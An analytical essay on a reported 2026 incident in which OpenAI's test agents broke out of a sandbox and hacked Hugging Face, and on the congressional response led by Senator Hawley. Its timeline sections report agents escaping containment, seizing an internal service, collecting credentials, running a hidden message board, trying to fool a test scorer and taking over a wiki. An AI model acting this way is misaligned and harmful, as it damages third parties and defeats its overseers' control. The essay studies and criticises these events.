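# Doubts about Senator Hawley's OpenAI investigation: Mother Jones and The Blaze, September 2026

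## The Hugging Face breach and how it became public, July to August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the break-in ended. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and opened a Senate investigation.

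In September 2026, Mother Jones, on the left, argued that Congress was not really cracking down on OpenAI, and The Blaze, on the right, asked how much of the danger was real and how much people had manufactured. Both doubts are hard to judge without a timeline of the summer's events, including when each company knew what had happened and when it told the public.

### What OpenAI was testing

Hugging Face runs a website where anyone can publicly share AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. It also holds private material, such as its own source code and datasets that customers choose not to publish.

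An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as code and web access. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent with a goal tries something, looks at the result and tries again, sometimes for days. A company can also run many copies of one model as separate agents at once, which is why the first reports referred to "the agent" and later ones to hundreds.

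Developers test such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computer system from which a model should not reach the outside world. OpenAI's sandbox let agents install software they needed but gave them no direct internet connection.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems on which developers score models) that measures whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The benchmark was new; the programmer Willison (2026) dates the paper describing it to 11 May. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from doing dangerous hacking work, because it wanted to know the most its models could do. The test therefore called for hacking, but nobody had asked for an attack on a real company.

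Two models took part in the breach. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used.

### The break-in and Hugging Face's notice of 16 July

According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's findings date the campaign from 9 to 13 July. The security expert Schneier (2026) quoted the summary of those findings at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The dates are compatible because Hugging Face included the time the agents spent on other people's systems preparing the attack.

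Over that weekend the agents collected passwords and access keys, copied four private repositories of source code and read some internal data. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, all of which seem to be connected to hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

Both companies at first said the agents broke in to cheat by finding the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour together and later revised that account. They concluded that the agents mainly aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it.

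Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the breach public on 16 July. The company announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion into part of its systems earlier that week, and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out "end to end". It had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the agents, but named two possibilities, a commercial model whose user had got round its restrictions or a freely downloadable model with none. Either would ordinarily suggest a human attacker. The notice did not suggest that an AI company's own test might be the source. After OpenAI came forward, however, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote on X that his company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quoted his post.

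In the notice, Hugging Face also complained about leading commercial AI models, and the complaint got a lot of attention. The company had first turned to these models to work out what the intruder had done, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own machines.

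On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed any of OpenAI's data.

### OpenAI's admission and the missing week

Two days later, on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about odd activity inside the company's research systems. Staff traced it to the hacking test and began shutting the test down. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced some of those credentials after the break-in there. Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident and had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

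OpenAI went public the next day with a statement titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI disclosed in the text, but not in the title, that a combination of its models had caused the incident, with safeguards reduced for the test, and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". It said its security team had discovered the activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on Hugging Face's side. It did not date either discovery.

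In Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), published on 25 July, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and called the FBI. Reuters put the companies' first contact about the hack at around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

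Reuters was right on the main point, and OpenAI's own report a month later gave nearly the same dates. The claim of internal discovery is true in a narrow sense, since OpenAI's own tool raised the alert of 19 July. But that alert concerned new activity on OpenAI's systems, six days after the Hugging Face break-in was over, and OpenAI did not at first know the two were related. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, it is not clear when OpenAI would have found out about the break-in.

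### The update of 28 July

Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI updated its statement on 28 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the 23 printed pages from Hugging Face, the victim, with the seven bullet points from OpenAI, the company responsible.

The bullet points contained new information. OpenAI wrote that it had never intended to release the prototype and had now deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It also disclosed that the agents had used login details exposed on the internet to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The agents had used two of the four accounts in the attack and had only read from the other two.

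According to what the companies disclosed that month, the agents broke into one company's platform and misused a handful of individual accounts elsewhere, a good deal more than the statement of 21 July had revealed. Some reports made it sound as if several companies had been hacked. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) called Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, the second company the agents had hacked. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Axios that one of Modal's customers had left a program open to anyone on the internet, that the agent had used it, and that Modal's own platform was never compromised. Hugging Face amended its timeline to match.

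The timing was awkward for OpenAI. It was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model and preparing a possible stock market listing, and Altman was in Washington that week to meet officials and lawmakers. In a podcast released on 28 July, Altman said that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. OpenAI later specified in a report that on 25 July it had halted all training and use of the prototype and of the models derived from it.

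### Earlier warnings

At the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI staff revealed a bigger problem than the week of late detection. Agents had compromised part of the company's own systems days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The report of 26 August gave the sequence of events.

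On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test, and the employees on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software service until it failed. Staff investigating the outage on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The staff took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to its maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the open internet.

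OpenAI concedes in the report that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. This seems mild, given that its staff had twice caught agents in the same kind of test doing things they should not have been able to do, and the second time had found a serious compromise. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the agents' communication with one another meant. That may well be so, but it is as much a failure of judgement inside the company as a failure of its alarms.

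Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the agents had strayed from them.

### Other incidents, and the first demands on OpenAI

OpenAI's admission prompted its rival Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed. Anthropic stressed that, unlike in OpenAI's case, Claude had not broken out of anything, since a setup error had left the test machines connected to the internet while the instructions told Claude they were not.

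More disclosures followed within a week. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise. Most of those actions came from an Anthropic model, and two came from GPT-5.6 Sol. On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had breached another company's systems.

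By then politicians and campaigners were already writing to Altman and to Congress. On 31 July Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, sent a letter asking OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The same day a coalition of advocacy groups and academics called for a congressional investigation in Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). On 3 August fifteen state attorneys general, all Republicans, sent a letter telling OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Another letter, from 29 House Democrats on 10 August, asked 23 questions and set a deadline two weeks later (Office of Greg Casar, 2026).

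These were all letters, and OpenAI could choose how fully to answer them. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further on 24 August by announcing a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to hand over records, to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Marshall, a Republican, took this step more than two weeks before Hawley opened his Senate investigation.

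Another disclosure hurt OpenAI's credibility shortly before Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents had targeted a wiki, only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any company lawyers had pressured them, which does not rule out pressure from other executives.

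## Hawley's letter of 9 September and the powers behind it

When Mother Jones and The Blaze published their articles, Hawley's investigation consisted of one letter. He had not yet held a hearing on the breach or issued a subpoena, and OpenAI still had time to answer.

Hawley wrote as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which also deals with the District of Columbia and the census. It is an odd subcommittee to investigate an AI company. Hawley connected the investigation to its work by asking what might happen if AI agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

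### The charges and the questions

Hawley's main charge was that OpenAI had been "reckless" to continue testing after its staff detected agents going rogue. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, the first report on the letter, described him as faulting the company for not taking more drastic action once researchers knew.

The best evidence for the charge came from OpenAI's own report of 26 August, which describes events from before the alert of 27 June. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* noted that agents posted the first entry on an unauthorised message board on 12 May and found a way onto the internet on 26 May. Late that month an internal team saw an agent both using the board and going online without permission. When hacking tests resumed in July, the agents soon had their message board running again.

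Hawley was right that OpenAI continued after warnings. It is harder to say whether "reckless" is the right word, because recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, and OpenAI says in its defence that the people who saw the signs misread them. It would help to know who approved the July restart and what they had heard about the events of May. The Next Web argued that these were now the useful questions, since OpenAI had already published so much about what happened.

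Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its report and that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, "had limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". Some redaction is reasonable in a public report on hacking, since the details of a software flaw can help the next attacker, but that doesn't justify keeping them from the Senate. When Hawley asked OpenAI and other companies for records in 2025, he offered to discuss confidentiality agreements for sensitive material.

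The 16 questions covered the breach and OpenAI's response to it. The document request was broader. Hawley wanted detailed internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions. He also asked for the company's policies and procedures and its records on handling rogue AI activity, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. The deadline for both was 1 October, three weeks after the letter. OpenAI first responded publicly by pointing to the report it had already published.

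Hawley also described the scale of the attack, citing more than 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages and files, according to The Blaze's article *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (Laidlaw, 2026). He gave the investigation a second subject, "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". Existential risk here means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

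OpenAI's files can show who approved a test and what that person knew. They might also show what OpenAI's staff believe about human extinction, but judging whether the staff are right requires other evidence.

### Blumenthal's letter of the same day

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also wrote to Altman on 9 September and wanted answers by 24 September, a week before Hawley's deadline. Blumenthal (2026) asked seven questions, several about how much OpenAI had let outsiders see.

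Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the METR and Redwood review and had supplied data from only one week. He asked why, whether OpenAI had refused the reviewers anything they requested, and whether they had unrestricted access to the logs of the agents' instructions for the whole period. These seem to me the most important questions in either letter. About ten weeks passed between the first message board entry and OpenAI's discovery of the breach, so a review of one week would miss most of the time when someone could have stopped the agents.

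Two more questions concerned the abandoned German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts there from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had failed to notice the posts over several weeks. He also noted that the researchers thought OpenAI had known by June and cut off the agents' access, and asked why, if so, it had not disclosed the incident.

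Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. He was following up an OpenAI employee's remark to Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

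The remaining questions were about GPT-6 Astra, a newer model released on 3 September. OpenAI had disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. Much of the monitoring of AI agents depends on reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and safety researchers had warned that technical changes in Astra could make this harder. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released such a model weeks after its agents had evaded its safeguards. If the researchers are right, an investigation like METR's might not be possible after the next breach.

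In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release, according to Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Blumenthal promoted the bill in his letter. He belongs to the minority party and chairs no committee or subcommittee, so he could not follow up his questions with a subpoena of his own.

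### What the subcommittee could do

Hawley could follow up with a subpoena, but he could not issue one alone. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rules of Procedure for the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management* (2025) applies the rules of the full committee and of the Senate to the subcommittee where relevant. The Senate's rules let committees and their subcommittees subpoena testimony and documents. By long-standing arrangement on the Homeland Security committee, a chairman needs the agreement of the ranking minority member, currently the senior Democrat, to issue a subpoena. If that member objects, the chairman can put the subpoena to a vote. The subcommittee needs at least one minority member present even for routine business.

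This requirement probably was not the serious obstacle it would be in many investigations, because Democrats were pressing OpenAI at least as hard as Hawley was.

A letter is much weaker than a subpoena. A company that ignores a letter commits no offence and faces no penalty, though it risks bad publicity and a later subpoena. A knowingly false answer to a congressional investigation can be a crime. If a company refuses a subpoena, the full Senate can vote to refer the refusal to federal prosecutors as contempt of Congress, which can mean up to a year in prison, or it can ask a federal court to order the company to comply.

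Axios, Kapko and Reuters described Hawley's demands, but none reported that he had threatened a subpoena. The Next Web wrote that 16 questions and a deadline "are not a subpoena" and that letters from Congress often produce documents that answer nothing. The Alabama Attorney General had gone further in August by issuing a subpoena.

OpenAI's earlier correspondence with Congress supports some of this pessimism. OpenAI replied to the House Democrats' 23 questions from August, but according to a follow-up letter from Greg Casar's House office, the reply pointed to the company's Black Hat conference talk, its blog post, its technical reports, and the METR and Redwood assessments. All of these were aimed at the public. A company can meet a deadline with this kind of reply without handing over any internal records.

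Hawley had used the same method before. In August 2025, as chairman of a different subcommittee, on crime and counterterrorism, he opened an investigation into Meta over chatbots that had held "romantic" conversations with children. The following month he widened it, requesting documents from OpenAI, Google, Snap and Character.AI as well, with a deadline of 17 October. According to his Senate office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had declined to testify.

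That campaign led to testimony from bereaved parents and, in April 2026, a 22–0 Senate Judiciary Committee vote for Hawley's GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. By June the full Senate had still not voted on the bill, and Hawley blamed pressure from tech companies. On this precedent, an investigation that begins with a letter can lead to testimony and a committee vote, but not necessarily to a law.

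### The week of the letter

Hawley wrote that he was acting on "new, disturbing evidence". According to Axios, he was responding to the findings in OpenAI's report, which was two weeks old by then. The talk of existential risk came from a more recent source.

On Tuesday 8 September, the day before the date on Hawley's letter, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that Coxon said he had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He accused them of "gambling with our lives". His claim that spread furthest, according to Kapko, was that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

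Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied in agreement. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said safeguards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, were lacking.

In his letter, Hawley told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had publicly put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. This seems to simplify what the researchers had said. Kapko traced the figure to Hubinger, and Reuters counted two viral warnings that week, not three. Coxon's best-known line gives no percentage, sets an earlier date and describes what others in the industry believe. Still, Hawley did not invent the alarm. Hubinger holds a senior safety post at a leading AI company and was speaking against his employer's commercial interest, or at least not obviously for it.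 But the 10% figure is his personal judgement, and neither he nor Coxon was reporting a new finding about the Hugging Face breach.

On Wednesday, the date of both senators' letters, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules on AI safety, according to The Next Web. One rule would require companies to give written notice when a model bypasses security controls.

A duty to report would have done little about the week in July when OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It might have mattered a good deal for the earlier incidents. OpenAI's staff saw an agent online without permission in May and found a compromised internal service on 5 July, but the public heard about neither until August. Had OpenAI been required to report them, someone outside the company could have asked whether the tests should resume.

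Other politicians made demands too. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access needed to assess OpenAI's models. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The reporter Rozen listed Democrats who called for new AI rules that week, including Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, both possible presidential candidates in 2028.

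The Next Web said Hawley mattered because he was a Republican, while earlier pressure had come from Democrats and state law officers. That overlooks Andy Ogles, a House Republican who had co-signed a letter to OpenAI in July. But Hawley was much better known and had a longer record on AI.

### Hawley, Trump and 2028

Hawley ended his argument to Altman by asking, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" He had been asking that question for years. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he asked Altman and the other witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?", according to his Senate office.

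By January 2026 he was one of the most vocal Republican sceptics of AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). He had introduced bills to stop companies training models on copyrighted works, make them disclose layoffs caused by AI, restrict AI collaboration with China and limit children's access to chatbots. He had also opposed Republican senator Ted Cruz's push to stop states from regulating AI.

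Existential risk was not prominent in any of this. In June 2026, a month before the breach, Hawley (2026) set out his views on jobs, data centres and safety in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*. By safety he meant the safety of children. He wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI was "your child's bedroom", and he did not mention extinction or rogue agents. The September letter was therefore a change of emphasis, although the bill he and Blumenthal had introduced a year earlier already listed loss of control among the dangers the government should track.

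Hawley's position put him at odds with President Trump, whose administration wanted rapid AI development and preferred voluntary safety standards. Republican leaders in Congress were closer to Trump. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), summarising a Politico article, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson favoured a voluntary framework. Senate majority leader John Thune thought that some "light touch" regulation would eventually be necessary. At a hearing on 30 September, after both magazine articles had appeared, Hawley called for new rules that were out of step with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

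Reporters have suggested a political motive. *Hawley's moves toward 2028 bid annoy White House* (Axios, 2026) described Trump and his allies as increasingly angry with Hawley, who seemed to be preparing to run for president. Besides AI, Hawley had broken with the White House on abortion and on the president's war powers. The Republican strategist Jason Roe told Politico that politicians who seized on worries about AI would probably win voters beyond their own party. Roe was speaking of politicians in general, but his description fits Hawley.

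Ambition may well explain why Hawley included a viral resignation in a letter about a hacking incident. It explains the letter's substance less well, because he was calling for AI companies to face lawsuits in 2023, well before voters cared much about the issue.

Hawley's distance from his own party mattered more for what the investigation could achieve. He could probably have got a subpoena with Democratic help. If OpenAI had refused to comply, he would have needed a full Senate vote, and Thune controls the Senate's timetable. A criminal case would also have required prosecutors who answer to Trump.

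## Mother Jones and the argument that Congress was not cracking down

Mother Jones, a left-leaning American magazine known for investigative reporting, argued in September 2026 that Congress was not really cracking down on OpenAI. A crackdown would at least require OpenAI to do something it would rather not do, such as hand over its internal records, send its executives to testify under oath or give up a kind of test. Members of both parties wrote angry letters to Altman that month, but none of the letters could force OpenAI to do any of these things.

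Campaigners who had wanted an investigation since July were not satisfied either. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had asked for much more than a letter. When Altman visited Washington in late July, J.B. Branch, who directs the group's federal AI policy work, wanted Congress to question him in public before he left town. "Voluntary disclosures after the fact are not a substitute for congressional oversight," Public Citizen quoted Branch as saying. Dozens of advocacy groups and academics then called the breach "a historic inflection point" in their open letter of 31 July, FedScoop reported. They asked for an investigation and for safeguards "grounded in law" to replace the companies' voluntary promises.

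Forty days later Hawley gave them the investigation, but not public questioning of Altman or a law. The progressive news site Common Dreams covered the reaction on 11 September in *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026), whose headline continued "But 'Only a Start'". That judgement is milder than Mother Jones's but compatible with it, because a worthwhile first step can still fall well short of a crackdown.

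The Next Web also doubted that a letter would achieve much, and it compared the American response with Europe's. The breach came under an obligation concerning serious incidents in the European Union's AI Act. The office that enforces the Act is small and may not do much with what it learns, but the obligation is legally binding, unlike a senator's letter.

### Casar's request for the logs

On 10 August, a month before Hawley sent his letter, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked it to release the logs, the detailed records of what the agents wrote and did. In the letter, which Casar's office published, they also called for hearings, a full investigation into OpenAI's culpability and federal rules to prevent a repeat. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints, according to *Congress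 sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Almost everything the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from summaries of the logs. With the logs themselves, outsiders could check whether OpenAI had left anything out.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late and without the logs. Two days later, Greg Casar told Altman in a follow-up letter that the response was "insufficient" and listed nine matters it had not settled. Casar's House office released the letter.

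Some of the nine questions are hard to answer. OpenAI may not know whether it has found every unauthorised action its agents took, and no company can guarantee that nothing similar will happen again. Other questions have short answers that would not help a hacker. Casar asked how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing. The company had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but did not count or describe them. He also asked whether OpenAI had told the police or any government agency about the breach, and whether, as reported, monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

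Casar also asked how OpenAI had classified the models involved in the breach under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. He asked who had made that decision and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. Either OpenAI had this information or it had failed to follow its own policy, and Congress had good reason to want to know which.

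This account of the exchange comes from Casar, who is not neutral. But his office published OpenAI's reply along with his criticism, so readers could compare the two.

OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour, but Casar described the reviewers as "hand-picked". He wrote that they had six days of supervised access, did not see all of the models' output and could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period doesn't match Blumenthal's figure of a single week's data, and one of the two men may have confused the length of the reviewers' access with the period they could study. On either account, the review did not cover the events of May.

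Casar asked for a public release of the logs, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to refuse, since the logs probably contain working attacks and perhaps passwords still in use. But he mentioned no offer from OpenAI to show the logs to Congress in confidence.

Casar also criticised Anthropic's response to a similar letter. According to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complained that the company had released no logs, had not fully answered most of the questions, and had not addressed how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. Anthropic had looked for incidents of its own in July and published what it found, but, like OpenAI, it was apparently much more willing to disclose what it chose than what members of Congress asked for.

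Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. It is not clear whether either did.

The August letters may have had some effect. OpenAI published its long technical report on 26 August, two days after the House Democrats' deadline, and Casar based much of his second letter on the published findings. But OpenAI had already started to describe the breach at the Black Hat conference, and it may well have published the report at the same time without any letter from Congress.

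Casar also had very little leverage over OpenAI. Democrats were the minority in the House, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which he chairs, is a group of like-minded members with no power to demand anything. He and other Democrats wrote separately to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to ask for hearings with the heads of the AI companies, warning that the incidents "may be the canary in the coal mine", Common Dreams reported. Stanciuc thought only Johnson could get the executives under oath. A Republican committee chairman could have done it too, but Johnson preferred voluntary standards for AI, and few chairmen would have wanted to cross him.

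The exchange is therefore good evidence of what a letter achieves when its author cannot follow it up, but weaker evidence about Hawley, who chaired a subcommittee and had a realistic way to get a subpoena.

### Hawley's requests to chatbot companies in 2025

Hawley's own investigation of chatbots a year earlier is a closer comparison, because it used the same method and involved OpenAI among other companies.

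On 18 September 2025, two days after the bereaved parents testified, Hawley wrote to Altman demanding documents on the risks ChatGPT posed to children and teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) quotes him as telling Altman that "your company's products are responsible" for grave harm. In the requests, which also went to four other companies, Hawley promised that "Congress will not look the other way", according to his Senate office.

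Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chaired the Senate's health committee, also wrote to OpenAI about chatbots and teenage suicide on 30 September (Cassidy, 2025). It was the second letter on the subject that Altman had received from a senior Republican senator in less than two weeks.

It is unclear what the five companies handed over, or whether all of them handed over anything. This does not prove that they refused, because companies normally send such records to committee staff in private, and the staff may use them to prepare questions or draft a bill without publishing them. But Hawley was willing to seek publicity, and a damaging internal document from Meta or OpenAI would have been very useful to him.

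The publicly visible results were the parents' testimony and the Judiciary Committee's vote for Hawley's GUARD Act. The testimony probably did more to win that vote than any records the companies supplied, although an outsider can't be sure.

This comparison is discouraging for the OpenAI investigation, because the Hugging Face breach has no equivalent of the parents. The main victim was a company, which had already published its own account. Most of what remained unknown was in OpenAI's staff messages and logs. An investigation that got testimony but no documents could work quite well on chatbots and children, but would probably do much less to explain why OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July.

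Hawley himself did not seem to think that demands from Congress were enough. His office's *ICYMI* on the 2025 hearing included the argument that the companies would not change until they had to face a jury. On that view, a Senate investigation is useful mainly for building support for letting people sue.

### Who in Congress would read the documents?

Even if OpenAI sent Hawley everything he asked for, his staff would have to make sense of it, and some critics doubted that Congress had the people to do so.

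Moran (2026) made this case in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, published on 18 September in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. The rest of the headline gives Moran's answer, "Staff Up". From 1974 Congress had its own advisers on science and technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied subjects such as acid rain and the accuracy of lie detectors. Newt Gingrich, then the Republican Speaker of the House, closed it in 1995. Lawmakers have since had fewer sources of advice from outside the industry. Moran adds that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which works out at more than 350.

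The shortage seems to be worse among Republicans, who controlled Congress. One person interviewed for Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* saw "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right".

The METR and Redwood review gives some idea of how hard the work would be. Roughly 1,200 agents had left far more text than a few people could read in six days, and the reviewers, who study AI models for a living, used AI to help analyse it. According to Casar, they warned that they could not rule out errors in the AI-assisted analysis. A Senate subcommittee that usually handles disaster management would find the material at least as difficult. Even if OpenAI complied fully with a document request, the staff could receive more than they could use.

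Even so, Congress would not have learned much more by September with more technical staff. Casar and Blumenthal already knew what to ask but could not make OpenAI answer. In his second letter, Casar identified the dates the outside review had missed and asked about the relevant OpenAI policies. Blumenthal's questions were just as pointed. The shortage of expertise would matter more later, when somebody had to read the logs or write a law that a company's lawyers could not easily get round.

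Congress is a little less helpless than Moran suggests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has a science and technology division that has written several reports on AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls such help invaluable but "not enough". Bringing back the old office might also be fairly simple. As Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back* points out, the law that created it is still in force, so Congress would only have to fund it. But the office might be too slow. Its major studies often took a year or more, while the events of the Hugging Face breach, from the first message board entry to Hawley's letter, took four months.

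### Lawmakers' investments and existing laws

Another explanation on the left was that many lawmakers had money in AI. The investigative news site Sludge counted 105 members of Congress, about one in five, whose households had invested in AI companies or firms that build AI infrastructure. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026) suggested that these investments might be one obstacle to regulation.

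It might be, but the count is weak evidence about OpenAI in particular. A definition that broad can include some of the most widely held shares in America, and OpenAI was not yet listed on the stock market, so an ordinary investor could not simply buy its shares. The figure does show that a fifth of Congress had a financial reason to hope the AI industry would do well, which is a good argument for stricter rules on lawmakers' investments, whatever one thinks of Hawley's letter. It does not show that anyone changed a vote or dropped an inquiry because of an investment.

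The American Prospect had published a different criticism three days before Moran's. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why politicians should panic when they could use existing laws. Alabama's attorney general had more or less done so with his subpoena under consumer protection law.

If Wimbish and Dayen are right, Mother Jones was worrying about the wrong institution, because federal agencies and the states enforce existing laws, not Congress. The Next Web counted 42 attorneys general conducting their own broader investigation. But consumer protection law was not written for an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test. A state can use it to investigate whether OpenAI misled its customers. It is much less clear that a state could use it to decide when such a test is safe to run, and a national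 rule on that would have to come from Congress.

### The case for taking Hawley's letter seriously

The main reply to Mother Jones is that congressional investigators normally request records by letter before they try to compel anyone, partly because a subpoena is easier to defend once a company has refused a polite request. Hawley's deadline was 1 October, so in mid-September it was too early to say that his investigation had failed. His letter did, however, come seven weeks after OpenAI's admission.

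Hawley's party was the other reason for optimism. The Next Web noted that US AI laws have historically needed support from both parties. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and neither party had that many seats.

But Hawley often disagreed with his party, so his support is weaker evidence of its views than another senator's might be. In January he was still betting that worries about children, jobs and electricity bills could turn Republicans against the big technology companies, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026).

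The unanimous committee vote on the GUARD Act is better evidence that Hawley could persuade other Republicans. But protecting children from chatbots is an easier cause than regulating how companies test their models.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal had also introduced a bill that would count as a crackdown by almost any standard. It would require developers to give the energy secretary their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A company that released an advanced model without complying would be fined $1 million a day. According to Reason, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". A year later Congress had not passed it. Mother Jones's complaint fits Congress as a whole better than it fits Hawley, who had proposed much harsher treatment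 of AI companies than most of his colleagues would support.

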